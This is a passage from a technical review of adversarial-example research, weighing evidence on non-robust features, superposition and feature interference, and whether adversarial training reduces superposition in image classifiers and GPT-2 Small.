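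To test this, they trained networks on the wrong-label images, so that the networks relied on non-robust features. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt from robust networks, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature responded to unrelated patterns, the networks trained on wrong-label images should do no better than chance. The ranges below cover images rebuilt from four robust networks, trained with Euclidean budgets from 1/16 to 1.

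| Test images | Trained with random targets | Trained with fixed targets | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt | 21.4–23.4% | 11.1–14.3% | 10% |
| ImageNet-9, rebuilt | 24.3–31.4% | 21.8–24.4% | 11.1% |

The traces of visible features that Goh measured could partly explain the random-target results, but not the fixed-target results. The fixed-target networks beat chance by only one to four points on CIFAR-10, but by more than ten on ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine classes of animal.

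The rebuilt images may not contain only robust features, because a network that resists perturbations of 1/16 may still use patterns that a slightly larger change would reverse. That is less likely for the network trained with a budget of 1, and the fixed-target network still classified 23.7% of its ImageNet-9 images correctly. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that some non-robust features respond to the same things as robust ones. It doesn't show what those things are, and the nose and whiskers are only illustrations.

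If Springer and colleagues are right, networks can differ in which patterns they learn even when the patterns are all present in the data. For example, many small parts of a dog predict "dog" about equally well, and two networks may learn different ones. Consistent with this, a standard network correctly classified only 58.3% of CIFAR-10 images rebuilt using another standard network, compared with 79.9% of those rebuilt using a slightly robust one. Targeted perturbations made for a slightly robust network also transferred far better than those made for a standard one. However, images rebuilt using a standard network still look much like the random pictures they started from, so some of the errors may come from that visible content rather than from differences between the networks' features.

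### Errors on unaltered photographs

A pattern that usually accompanies one class sometimes appears with another, so non-robust features might also mislead a network when nobody is attacking it. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They selected the photographs that a standard network got wrong and a robust network of the same design got right. Across six pairs of networks, these made up 4.3% to 5.0% of the validation set. Their main pair, two ResNet-50s, produced 2,140 such photographs. Only the robust network got another 5,002 wrong, and both networks got 9,787 wrong.

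The researchers suspected that high frequencies, meaning detail that changes over a few pixels, caused the errors. When they filtered these out, the standard network classified 31.8% of the 2,140 photographs correctly. They then transplanted the high frequencies onto photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The combined images received the original photograph's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. As a check, they split the misread photographs into high and low frequencies and recombined them, which preserved the wrong label 99.9% of the time. They conclude that the fine detail misleads the network only when it aligns with the rest of the photograph it came from.

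However, these photographs were chosen because the standard network had misclassified them, so its accuracy on them started at 0% and could only stay the same or rise. Many photographs lie close to the boundary between two answers, and almost any change will push some of them across it. On photographs that both networks had classified correctly, the same filter could not raise accuracy, and it lowered it from 100% to 85.1%.

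A control would show how much of the 31.8% comes from this selection. One could filter the 9,787 photographs that both networks misclassify and count how many recover, or repeat the selection with a second standard network in place of the robust one. Zhang and colleagues report neither control. They do show that the recovery after zooming in doesn't depend on how they resize the picture, but this doesn't address the selection problem.

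In the cropping test, trimming 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 photographs from the set and brought in 873 others, though some of the 738 may have left because the robust network now got them wrong. The crop leaves nearly all the fine detail in place, so unstable answers near a decision boundary could explain both this turnover and much of the recovery after filtering.

The 0.17% figure is also narrow because it counts only mixtures that received exactly the same wrong label, out of a thousand possible labels. It doesn't measure how often the transplanted detail caused other errors. The detail was also added only to photographs that were easy enough for both networks to classify correctly.

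A set of this size also needs no special explanation. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), all 66 ImageNet models were correct on the same 27.8% of validation images and wrong on another 4.7%. On the remaining two thirds, some models were right and others wrong. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) reports that as two models' training methods diverge, there are more images that only one of them gets right, and adversarial training differs a good deal from standard training. However, *Beyond accuracy* (2020) reports that the errors of sixteen standard convolutional networks were more consistent with one another than people's errors were. Two standard networks might therefore disagree less often than a standard and a robust one, but only a direct comparison would show by how much.

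There is better evidence that high frequencies can help a network. In the Distill exchange, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks showed that models can learn to classify images from the high-frequency part alone. Engstrom and colleagues consider this another example of learning from data that look meaningless to people. In Zhang's experiment, a stronger filter cut the standard network's accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on the 5,002 photographs that only it had classified correctly. This is consistent with the network relying on fine detail, although here too the way the photographs were selected could account for part of the drop.

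Zhang and colleagues also checked whether different networks misread the same photographs. They divided the number of photographs that two sets share by the number in either set. The result was between 0.40 and 0.47 when they changed only the robust network's training budget, and mostly below 0.15 between different designs. Two unrelated sets of this size would score about 0.02, so several designs misread some of the same photographs. But most photographs in any one set are there because of the particular networks that Zhang's team compared.

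## How features that share dimensions can be attacked together

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled one network, but other networks learned nothing from them, so they must have exploited something specific to that network, possibly how it arranges its internal features. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions overlap, and an attacker can change one feature's reading by changing the others.

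### Interference on ordinary inputs and on chosen ones

If a layer's activation vector h is a sum of feature directions v of length 1, each multiplied by its strength a, the reading of feature j is

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own strength. Every other feature adds its strength times its overlap with this feature, which is the cosine of the angle between their directions. If all the directions are at right angles, the overlaps are zero and the reading equals the feature's own strength.

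On ordinary inputs, most features are inactive, so most terms in the sum are zero. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) calculates the average interaction between two dictionary features as the product of their overlap, how often both are active, and the average product of their strengths when both are active. With an overlap of 0.3, joint activity on 1% of inputs and an average product of 0.25, the interaction is 0.00075. If two features are never active together, their interaction is zero even when their directions overlap heavily.

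A network can also filter out interference, as long as the total stays small. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains that a negative constant added before a ReLU turns small false readings into zero. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a few measurements, guarantees recovery with high probability for random inputs, but not for inputs chosen to make it fail.

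In a layer of 300 dimensions, 1,000 evenly spread directions typically overlap by about 0.05, some positively and some negatively. If ten features are active at strength 1, their contributions to the reading of another feature partly cancel and shift it by about 0.16. An attacker who changes each of the other features by 0.01, matching the sign of each change to the sign of the overlap, shifts that reading by about 0.5. The small changes add up, as they do in a linear unit whose input is a whole photograph. Stevinson and colleagues see their account as a refinement of that explanation, in which the overlaps determine which directions are sensitive.

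### An attack on five features in two dimensions

Elhage's group found five features arranged in a pentagon, 72° apart in two dimensions. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the reading of feature 1 and can change the strength of each feature by at most 0.2. The best choice is to strengthen every feature whose overlap with feature 1 is positive and weaken every feature whose overlap is negative.

| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Overlap | Change in strength | Effect on the reading |
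|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | +0.2 | +0.200 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.309 | +0.2 | +0.062 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.809 | −0.2 | +0.162 |
| 4 | 144° | −0.809 | −0.2 | +0.162 |
| 5 | 72° | 0.309 | +0.2 | +0.062 |

The reading rises by about 0.65. With five dimensions and directions at right angles, it would rise by only 0.2.

The filter doesn't stop this attack. Suppose only feature 2 is active, at strength 0.5, and the network subtracts 0.2 from each reading before the ReLU. Before the attack, feature 1 has a reading of 0.15, so its output is zero. The attack raises the reading to 0.80 and the output to 0.60, although it raises feature 1 itself by only 0.2.

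In the example, inactive features can go below zero. If they couldn't, the attacker could use only features 1, 2 and 5, and the reading would rise by 0.32.

### Vulnerability as superposition forms

Elhage and colleagues tested this effect in small networks that compress a list of feature strengths x into fewer dimensions and then try to rebuild it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The columns of W are the feature directions, so W^T W is a table of their overlaps. Without superposition, the first feature's row is 1 followed by zeros. Superposition replaces those zeros with small positive and negative numbers, all of which the attacker can use.

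They limited the Euclidean size of each attack to a tenth of the average size of an input. Under such a limit, the best attack on a feature is proportional to that feature's row in the table. In the pentagon, an attack of size 0.2 can raise the reading of feature 1 by 0.32, compared with 0.2 if the features didn't overlap. They calculated this attack for every feature and used the one that did the most damage. As the features became sparser and superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without superposition, closely following the number of features per dimension.

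They had first tried gradient descent, but it struggled on very sparse inputs because the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time, leaving little gradient to follow. They also point out that the weakness can remain with unlimited training data, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features in this task.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity and attacked them by adding a little noise and taking one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but it dipped where the features formed pairs of opposites. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as on the number of features per dimension. Because Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by changing the data's sparsity, the networks were also tested on different data. They argue that this should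 make the networks trained on sparser data look more robust, which would hide part of the effect rather than create it.

### The best perturbation for a linear classifier

These networks rebuild their input, whereas most adversarial attacks aim at a wrong label. Stevinson and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers, most of them zero, divided into one block per class. The correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network maps the list x to m dimensions and then calculates a score for each of k classes:

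$$h = W_e x, \qquad z_c = w_c \cdot h$$

When there are fewer dimensions (m) than classes (k), the class directions w can't all be at right angles to each other. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one. In this task, anyone can check this by recomputing the correct class after the attack.

Suppose the correct class is s and the attacker wants the network to prefer class t. After a perturbation δ, the lead of t over s is

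$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot h \;+\; (w_t - w_s)\cdot W_e\,\delta$$

The attacker can't change the first part. The second part is the dot product of δ with the vector g = W_e^T(w_t − w_s). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, and it reaches that limit when they point the same way. With a Euclidean budget of ε, the best perturbation is therefore

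$$\delta^{*} = \varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)}{\lVert W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)\rVert}$$

In the trained networks, each class's inputs enter the layer along nearly the same direction that the network uses to read that class. The attack therefore changes the inputs of any class c in proportion to the dot product of w_c with w_t − w_s. If the classes' directions are at right angles to each other, this product is zero for every class except s and t.

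In the pentagon, overlap lets the attacker use the other classes. For example, the input could have one number per class, with the attacker trying to change the prediction from class 1 to class 2 on a budget of 0.1.

| Class | Dot product with w₂ − w₁ | Input before | Change | Input after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.691 | 0.5 | −0.037 | 0.463 |
| 2 | 0.691 | 0.4 | +0.037 | 0.437 |
| 3 | 1.118 | 0.1 | +0.060 | 0.160 |
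| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.118 | 0.1 | −0.060 | 0.040 |

Class 1 still has the largest input, so it is still the correct answer. But its score falls from 0.57 to 0.48 while the score of class 2 rises from 0.50 to 0.60, so the network outputs "class 2". The attack changes the inputs of classes 3 and 5 most, though neither class is the correct answer or the network's output. If the network had five dimensions, with the features at right angles, the best attack of this size would change the inputs of classes 1 and 2 to 0.43 and 0.47. The network would again output "class 2", but this would be correct because class 2 would have the largest input.

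Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) to compare the perturbations the formula predicts with those that projected gradient descent found. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with 0.00 for random directions.

A good gradient attack should end up close to the formula whether or not the directions overlap, because in a linear network the gradient of the lead is the same vector g for every input. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the formula alone doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

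Adding a ReLU and constants to the class scores left the similarity at 0.96 and 0.92 for the two larger networks. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, still reached a similarity of 0.55 with 90 classes.

### Networks with less overlap

Removing the overlap is a better test of the cause. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the layer as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. They then varied the number of classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attacks with a budget of 0.2.

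| Classes per dimension | 5 dimensions | 2 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 87.2% | 75.8% |
| 3 | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 11.1% |

The first row is below 100% even though no attack succeeded in the strict sense. Ordinary mistakes, or perturbations that changed the correct class, could explain the difference.

Each step down the table also adds classes, which might make the task harder for other reasons. But a network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions was more robust (87.2%) than one with 4 classes in 2 dimensions (75.8%), so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation.

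In another control, the team kept one class direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not affect that class's inputs, as the formula predicts. Together, these controls are good evidence that overlap causes the vulnerability in this task.

### Why an attack may work on a second network

The formula also suggests why perturbations transfer. Suppose a second network has the same directions as the first, but all rotated by a matrix Q. Its best perturbation points along

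$$(Q W_e)^\top (Q w_t - Q w_s) = W_e^\top Q^\top Q\,(w_t - w_s) = W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

because Q^T Q is the identity for a rotation. Two networks with different weights therefore share their best attacks if the angles between their feature directions are the same.

Whether separately trained networks learn the same angles depends on the data. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different seeds on three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs varied independently. In the second, classes came in pairs that tended to be active together. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours were often active together. The similarity figures below are correlations between two networks' overlaps, for six classes in two dimensions.

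| Training data | Similarity of overlaps | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.92 | 98% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |

Superposition therefore doesn't guarantee transfer. When inputs are independent, many arrangements work equally well, and each network learns its own. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, found something similar in a preliminary study of small networks with independent features. The useful connections between features matched in two networks trained from different seeds, but the interference was unrelated. With longer training, the interference became more structured but still didn't match between networks.

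This could also explain why some perturbations transfer between networks and others, like Nakkiran's, don't. An attack should transfer only when it uses overlaps that many networks have in common. Nakkiran didn't measure overlaps, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

There is some evidence that different language models share patterns of interference between features. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for pairs of dictionary features that are unrelated in meaning but interfere with each other in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They report that interventions based on patterns common to both models also had predictable effects on much larger ones, including Llama-3.1-70B, and did not require access to the larger models' internals. However, features that seem unrelated to people may still occur together in text, which could explain why different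 models arrange them similarly.

### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with an extra narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores. For each successful attack from class s to class t, they calculated two numbers for every class c:

$$r_c = w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s), \qquad a_c = \nabla_x z_c \cdot \delta$$

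The first quantity depends only on how the class directions overlap. The second estimates how much the change in pixels raises the score of class c. If attacks exploit the overlaps, the two should be positively correlated across classes. The team left out classes s and t because any successful attack has to affect them.

In one example, a perturbation that made the network label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, using perturbations with an L∞ norm of at most 2/255.

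| Bottleneck dimensions | Average size of overlap | Correlation of r and a | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

As the bottleneck widens, the overlaps shrink and the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.16. The poor accuracy of the narrowest networks doesn't explain this trend, because in ResNet-50 networks the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.33 while clean accuracy stays between 94.5% and 97.2%.

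Part of the correlation follows from how the team defined the two numbers. The class scores are linear in the bottleneck's activations, so both numbers are dot products with the same class directions. One uses w_t − w_s, and the other uses the shift that the attack causes in the bottleneck. A successful attack has to move the activations at least partly along w_t − w_s. They have few other ways to move in two dimensions, so a high correlation is easier to get there than in ten. The correlation shows that the overlaps shape an attack's side effects, but it is weaker evidence that they make the attack possible.

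The last column of the table shows that attacks succeed just as well where the correlation is low. With two bottleneck dimensions, the attack fools the network on 80% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly, and with ten dimensions, on 85%. Giving the network a dimension for every class removed the vulnerability in the artificial task but did not reduce it here.

Stevinson and colleagues interpret the flat column differently, concluding that adversarial vulnerability isn't just a symptom of too little capacity. As the bottleneck widened, accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged images rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, while accuracy under attack hardly changed. Their conclusion seems right, but if overlap between class directions were the main cause of the vulnerability, accuracy under attack should have improved as the overlap shrank.

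A defender of the account can reply that the bottleneck is only one layer. Earlier layers may hold many more features than dimensions, and an attack could exploit interference there. Gorton and Lewis argue that such errors would build up from layer to layer. To test this, researchers would need to know the features in those layers, for example from a sparse autoencoder. Stevinson and colleagues took a first step by replacing the activations at one layer of a CLIP model with an autoencoder's reconstruction. The attacks still worked, with accuracy at 11% or less for the four layers they list. The reconstruction therefore keeps most of what the attack changes, but the experiment doesn't show that the change is interference.

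### How far the result reaches

The bottleneck is artificial, but some ordinary networks also have one. ResNet-18 calculates scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions, or about half a dimension per class. The closest comparison in the experiments is a transformer with 100 dimensions for the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, where the correlation was 0.40.

Training can also leave a wide layer with few dimensions in use. Stevinson and colleagues removed the bottleneck from their CIFAR-10 transformer and varied weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small. With the strongest weight decay, 6 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the correlation was 0.79. With the weakest, which they also used for the networks with a bottleneck, 29 dimensions were needed, and the correlation was 0.14. They suggest that standard training techniques may make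 networks vulnerable in this way. But the correlation describes the structure of successful attacks, so a higher correlation doesn't show that more attacks succeed.

The similarity between networks may also depend on how they were trained. Transformers that learned CIFAR-10 from scratch had similar overlaps across seeds, with related classes such as cats and dogs close together. Transformers pretrained on millions of other images reached nearly 100% accuracy, and their classes ended up evenly spaced in an order that varied from seed to seed. If transfer depends on these overlaps, attacks should transfer less well between the pretrained networks.

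Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. They expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, which may be superposition in networks short of capacity and something else in others. Gorton and Lewis go further and seriously consider that superposition may be the primary cause. They add evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition, but they could not vary superposition directly in a real network. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to speculate about how important it is in practice, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* treats that question as unresolved.

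### Interference and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues attribute vulnerability to faint patterns in the data, while the interference account attributes it to how a network stores its features. Either cause can make a network vulnerable without the other. In the artificial classification task, no faint pattern predicts the class better than the visible sums do, but overlapping directions still make the network easy to fool. In the Gaussian example that Ilyas and colleagues analyse, a single weighted sum separates the two classes and no features share dimensions, but a small change to the input can still change the predicted class.

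A single perturbation can also work through both causes. A faint pattern in a photograph may activate one internal feature, which then shifts the readings of other features that overlap with it. Stevinson and colleagues add that a feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on how its direction lies relative to the directions that decide the answer. They present their account as a complement to the earlier one.

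Interference alone does not seem to explain the wrong-label experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks learned from the altered images because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. The pentagon gives this some support when the targets are random. Averaged over the four possible starting classes, an attack towards class 2 raises the input of class 2 more than that of any other class, so a new network could learn something true from it.

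With fixed targets, the pentagon gives the opposite result. If the target for every image of class 1 is class 2, the attack raises the input of class 3 more than that of class 2. A network that learned from those changes would tend to label ordinary examples of class 3 as "class 2". Yet the fixed-target networks of Ilyas and colleagues did far better than guessing on ordinary images. Other arrangements of features might fit this result better than the pentagon, but the simplest explanation is that those perturbations also contained patterns that really predict the target class.

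## Whether robust networks pack fewer features together

If overlap between features makes networks easy to fool, adversarial training should reduce the overlap, because it trains networks to resist attacks. Researchers have tested this prediction on small artificial networks, image classifiers and a language model, with conflicting results. Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training as a way to reduce superposition, but prioritized other methods because of its cost and complexity.

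### Fewer features per dimension in small networks

Gorton and Lewis took up the idea in their networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. In such a network, the weights show directly how many features it represents:

$$\text{features per dimension} = \frac{\lVert W \rVert_F^2}{m}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared weights, and m is the number of dimensions. Each feature the network represents has a direction of length about 1, so it adds about 1 to the sum, while a dropped feature adds almost nothing. A network that represents 60 of the 100 features in 20 dimensions scores 60/20 = 3, and any score above 1 means superposition.

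Gorton and Lewis trained one set of networks in the ordinary way and another on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. For the same data, the adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable to attack. In the networks they examined most closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large after ordinary training as after adversarial training.

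The number of features per dimension doesn't explain all of the difference, because robust networks were often harder to fool than it would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others, which would also explain why vulnerability dips when features form pairs of opposites. Adversarial training might also help in ways unrelated to superposition, for example by raising the threshold that a reading must pass before it has any effect.

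### Autoencoder error as a stand-in for superposition

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis needed an indirect measure for ResNet-18. They took versions that another group had trained on ImageNet with Euclidean budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. Each autoencoder could use only 8, 16 or 32 dictionary features at a time. At each of these limits, the more robust the network, the lower the reconstruction error. (The paper gives the last stage of the network 2,048 dimensions, but ResNet-18 has 512 there, so the description contains a mistake somewhere.)

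They argue that a network with more superposition has more features in total and more of them active at once, which makes its activations harder to reconstruct. They have no hypothesis for what else could lower the reconstruction error.

The total number of features can rise while the number active at once falls. Suppose a standard network has 100 features, and each image activates 12 of them with equal strength and in nearly perpendicular directions. An autoencoder limited to 8 active features per image misses four of them, which account for about a third of the activation vector's squared length. If a robust network has 200 features but activates only 8 per image, the same autoencoder can reconstruct everything, so its error falls to zero even though the network has twice as many features.

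Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary features each image activates. In the last stage of ResNet-18, the average was 126 for clean images and 351 for images attacked with projected gradient descent. They would expect this increase if attacks exploit interference. But attacked images also differ from the images the autoencoder was trained on, and that alone might make them activate more features. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

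### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues use the autoencoder differently. They add up each dictionary feature's strength z over many inputs s, divide by the total for all features, and calculate the entropy of the resulting shares:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}, \qquad F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

F is the number of effective features, and N is the number of units in the layer. By their definition, a layer is in superposition when ψ is above 1.

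If an autoencoder finds four features in a layer with two units, and each feature has a quarter of the total activity, F is 4 and ψ is 2. If one feature dominates, with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94, so F falls to about 2.6 and ψ to about 1.3.

To check the measure, the group trained 100 small networks that compress 20 features into 5 units. The values they obtained through autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with reference values from the networks' own weights.

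They then applied the measure to networks with and without adversarial training. The effect depended on how hard the task was and how large the network was:

| Network and task | Effect of adversarial training on the count |
|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | Rose to as much as twice the original |
| Small networks, ten classes | Fell by up to 60%, mostly in early layers |
| One hidden layer of 8 units, digits | Fell for every number of classes |
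| One hidden layer of 512 units, digits | Rose, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Fell by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | Rose to as much as four times the original |

When the group cut ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width, the increase in the deep layers disappeared. They conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features to a network with spare capacity and removes features from one that is short of capacity. They can't explain some other patterns. With three classes, for example, moderate adversarial training raised the count and stronger training lowered it below the starting point.

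These results contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces the number of features. They are weaker evidence about overlap, because the formula for F contains no angles between directions. The formula also gives little weight to rare features, even though an attacker can activate features that ordinary images rarely activate. The group reports changes relative to the standard network, so a fourfold increase could be a rise from 0.2 to 0.8 effective features per unit, which would not involve any superposition in their sense.

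### Why the two studies can disagree

The two measures could lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. In the example with 12 and then 8 active features, the reconstruction error falls, which Gorton and Lewis would interpret as less superposition. But if all the features have equal shares, F rises from 100 to 200, which Bereska's group would interpret as more superposition.

The tasks also differ. Both groups studied ResNet-18, but Gorton and Lewis used versions trained on ImageNet's thousand categories, while Bereska's group used CIFAR-10's ten. By the reasoning of Bereska's group, ResNet-18 could have too little capacity for ImageNet but plenty for CIFAR-10, so the number of features might really fall in the first case and rise in the second. The artificial networks are short of capacity by design, with 100 features for 20 dimensions. Measuring effective features in the ImageNet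 networks would test this explanation.

Some of the disagreement could also come from the autoencoders. Bereska's group set the sparsity penalty λ to 0.1 throughout, so an autoencoder omits an isolated feature whose strength is below 0.05, because including it would raise the sparsity penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. The autoencoder would omit a feature at 0.04 but include it if adversarial training doubled all the activations, raising the feature to 0.08. The count can therefore rise without any new feature in the network, unless researchers first rescale the activations, as Gorton and Lewis did. Bereska's group found in a separate test that too weak a penalty inflates the count, and they recommend using the measure only to compare networks under identical settings. Even then, the comparison may be skewed if the networks' activations differ in scale.

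### Dropping the features built to be non-robust

Neither study identifies which features a network drops. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training removes what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. Elimadi tested this on the same kind of network, again with 100 features in 20 dimensions, by multiplying 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and calling them robust, and multiplying the other 70 by 0.2 and calling them non-robust.

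After adversarial training, the networks had dropped exactly those 70 features at all four levels of sparsity. After ordinary training, they had dropped none at the two highest levels, so the adversarial training caused the loss.

However, choosing 6.0 and 0.2 makes this result hard to avoid. At a sparsity of 0.88, an average input has three or four strong features active, each with a value between 5.3 and 6, so the input's length is about 10. The attacker's budget is a tenth of the average length, or about 1. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can change it by five times its largest possible value. Training also does little to preserve weak features, since reconstructing one perfectly reduces the squared error by at most 0.04, compared with up to 36 for a strong one.

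The non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues differ importantly from Elimadi's because they help a great deal with predicting the label. Elimadi's task has no labels, and the paper calls its version of the distinction between robust and non-robust features an approximation. A fairer test would make some easily changed features as valuable to the network as the robust ones, then check whether adversarial training still removes them.

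Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more interference than the ones the network kept. The paper calculates interference from

$$G = W W^\top$$

where W has 20 rows, one per hidden unit, and 100 columns, one per feature. G is therefore a 20 by 20 table that compares hidden units. Comparing features requires W^T W, which is 100 by 100. Elimadi averages the results separately for kept and dropped features, which would be impossible with only 20 values, so the formula may be a misprint.

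Even with the right table, the comparison would mean little. Elimadi counts a feature as dropped when its direction is shorter than 0.01, which is too short to affect any other feature much. If normalising W scales every direction to length 1, as the paper's values near −1 for kept features suggest, the calculation treats dropped features as if the network still used them.

If Elimadi's explanation is right, the network may become robust because it stops using features that an attacker can easily change, with less superposition as a side effect. The evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition would then fit the account of Ilyas and colleagues and the interference account equally well.

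### A language model before and after adversarial training

Elimadi moved to a real language model in September 2026 with *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. The study starts from the same copy of GPT-2 Small and continues training it on a billion tokens, either normally, to produce a standard model, or with attacks, to produce a robust one. Since words can't change by tiny amounts, the attacks shift the vectors that the model looks up for them. After training, an attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36.

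Both models could still identify who receives something. For example, "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to" should be followed by "Anna". The standard model was right on 99.6% of such prompts and the robust one on 99.4%, so differences inside the models can't come from one of them being worse at the task.

With autoencoders of the same size and sparsity, the reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model than for the standard one. On the names task, the robust model had 1,196 active dictionary features, 26% fewer than the standard model's 1,612. Both differences had the same direction across three autoencoder seeds.

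To check that the autoencoders weren't responsible, Elimadi also measured how quickly the variation in the activations falls off from the most variable directions to the least. The fall-off was generally steeper in the more robust models, so their activations are also simpler by a measure that doesn't use an autoencoder.

This check also suggests another reason for the lower reconstruction error. An autoencoder can reconstruct activations more easily when most of their variation lies in a few directions, however much the features overlap. The overlaps might even be larger, since in Stevinson and colleagues' experiments with weight decay, vision transformers that used fewer dimensions showed more of the attack pattern that overlap predicts. So in GPT-2, and perhaps in ResNet-18, a lower reconstruction error doesn't establish that there is less superposition.

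Elimadi mainly asked whether simpler activations also mean a smaller circuit. The model has 32,491 connections between its parts. The test keeps the most important connections as they are, gives the rest the values they would have on a prompt with the names swapped, and measures how much of the model's normal performance on the task remains.

| Connections kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
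| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

With 512 connections, the standard model keeps more of its performance than the robust model does. To keep 90%, the standard model needs 4,000 connections and the robust model needs 1,000. Elimadi reports that keeping 95% takes 16,000 connections in the standard model and 2,000 in the robust one, an eightfold difference. But the robust model falls back to 92% with 4,000 connections and stays above 95% only from 8,000 onwards, which would make the difference twofold. The robust model also needed fewer connections at high accuracy with other attack strengths and with a second collection of text, so its advantage is probably real, though the size is uncertain.

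Fewer active features therefore didn't mean a smaller circuit at every level of accuracy. The robust model also became worse at another task, continuing a sentence with a year later than one already mentioned. Its score fell from 0.67 to 0.44, so the model may be simpler partly because it lost some ability.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

The studies of real networks in this section all change a network's robustness and then look at its features. To find out whether superposition makes real networks vulnerable, researchers would have to change the superposition and then measure robustness. Stevinson and colleagues came closest. In their experiments with narrow layers, accuracy under attack hardly changed as the overlap shrank, but they controlled the overlap in only one layer. Bereska's group suggests designing networks to limit superposition.

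One could train several copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, without any attacks, and penalise overlap between features in every layer by a different amount in each copy. The copies would need similar accuracy on clean images. They would also need to use the same patterns in the photographs, since the penalty might make a network drop its non-robust features. Repeating the wrong-label experiment with perturbations made for each copy would help to check this. If the copies use the same patterns, a new network should learn about equally well from each set of perturbations.

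If accuracy under AutoAttack then rose steadily as the overlap fell, superposition would be a major cause of vulnerability in that classifier. If accuracy stayed near zero even with very little overlap, some other weakness must be enough for the attacks to succeed. The penalty would be the hardest part because researchers can only estimate the features' directions, so they would have to confirm that the overlap had really fallen, using several autoencoder seeds and at least one other method.

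## Whether people respond to the same image patterns

The experiments covered so far tested only networks, so they don't show whether people respond to the patterns in adversarial perturbations, which researchers often describe as invisible or meaningless to people. Finding out requires showing people the images and recording their answers.

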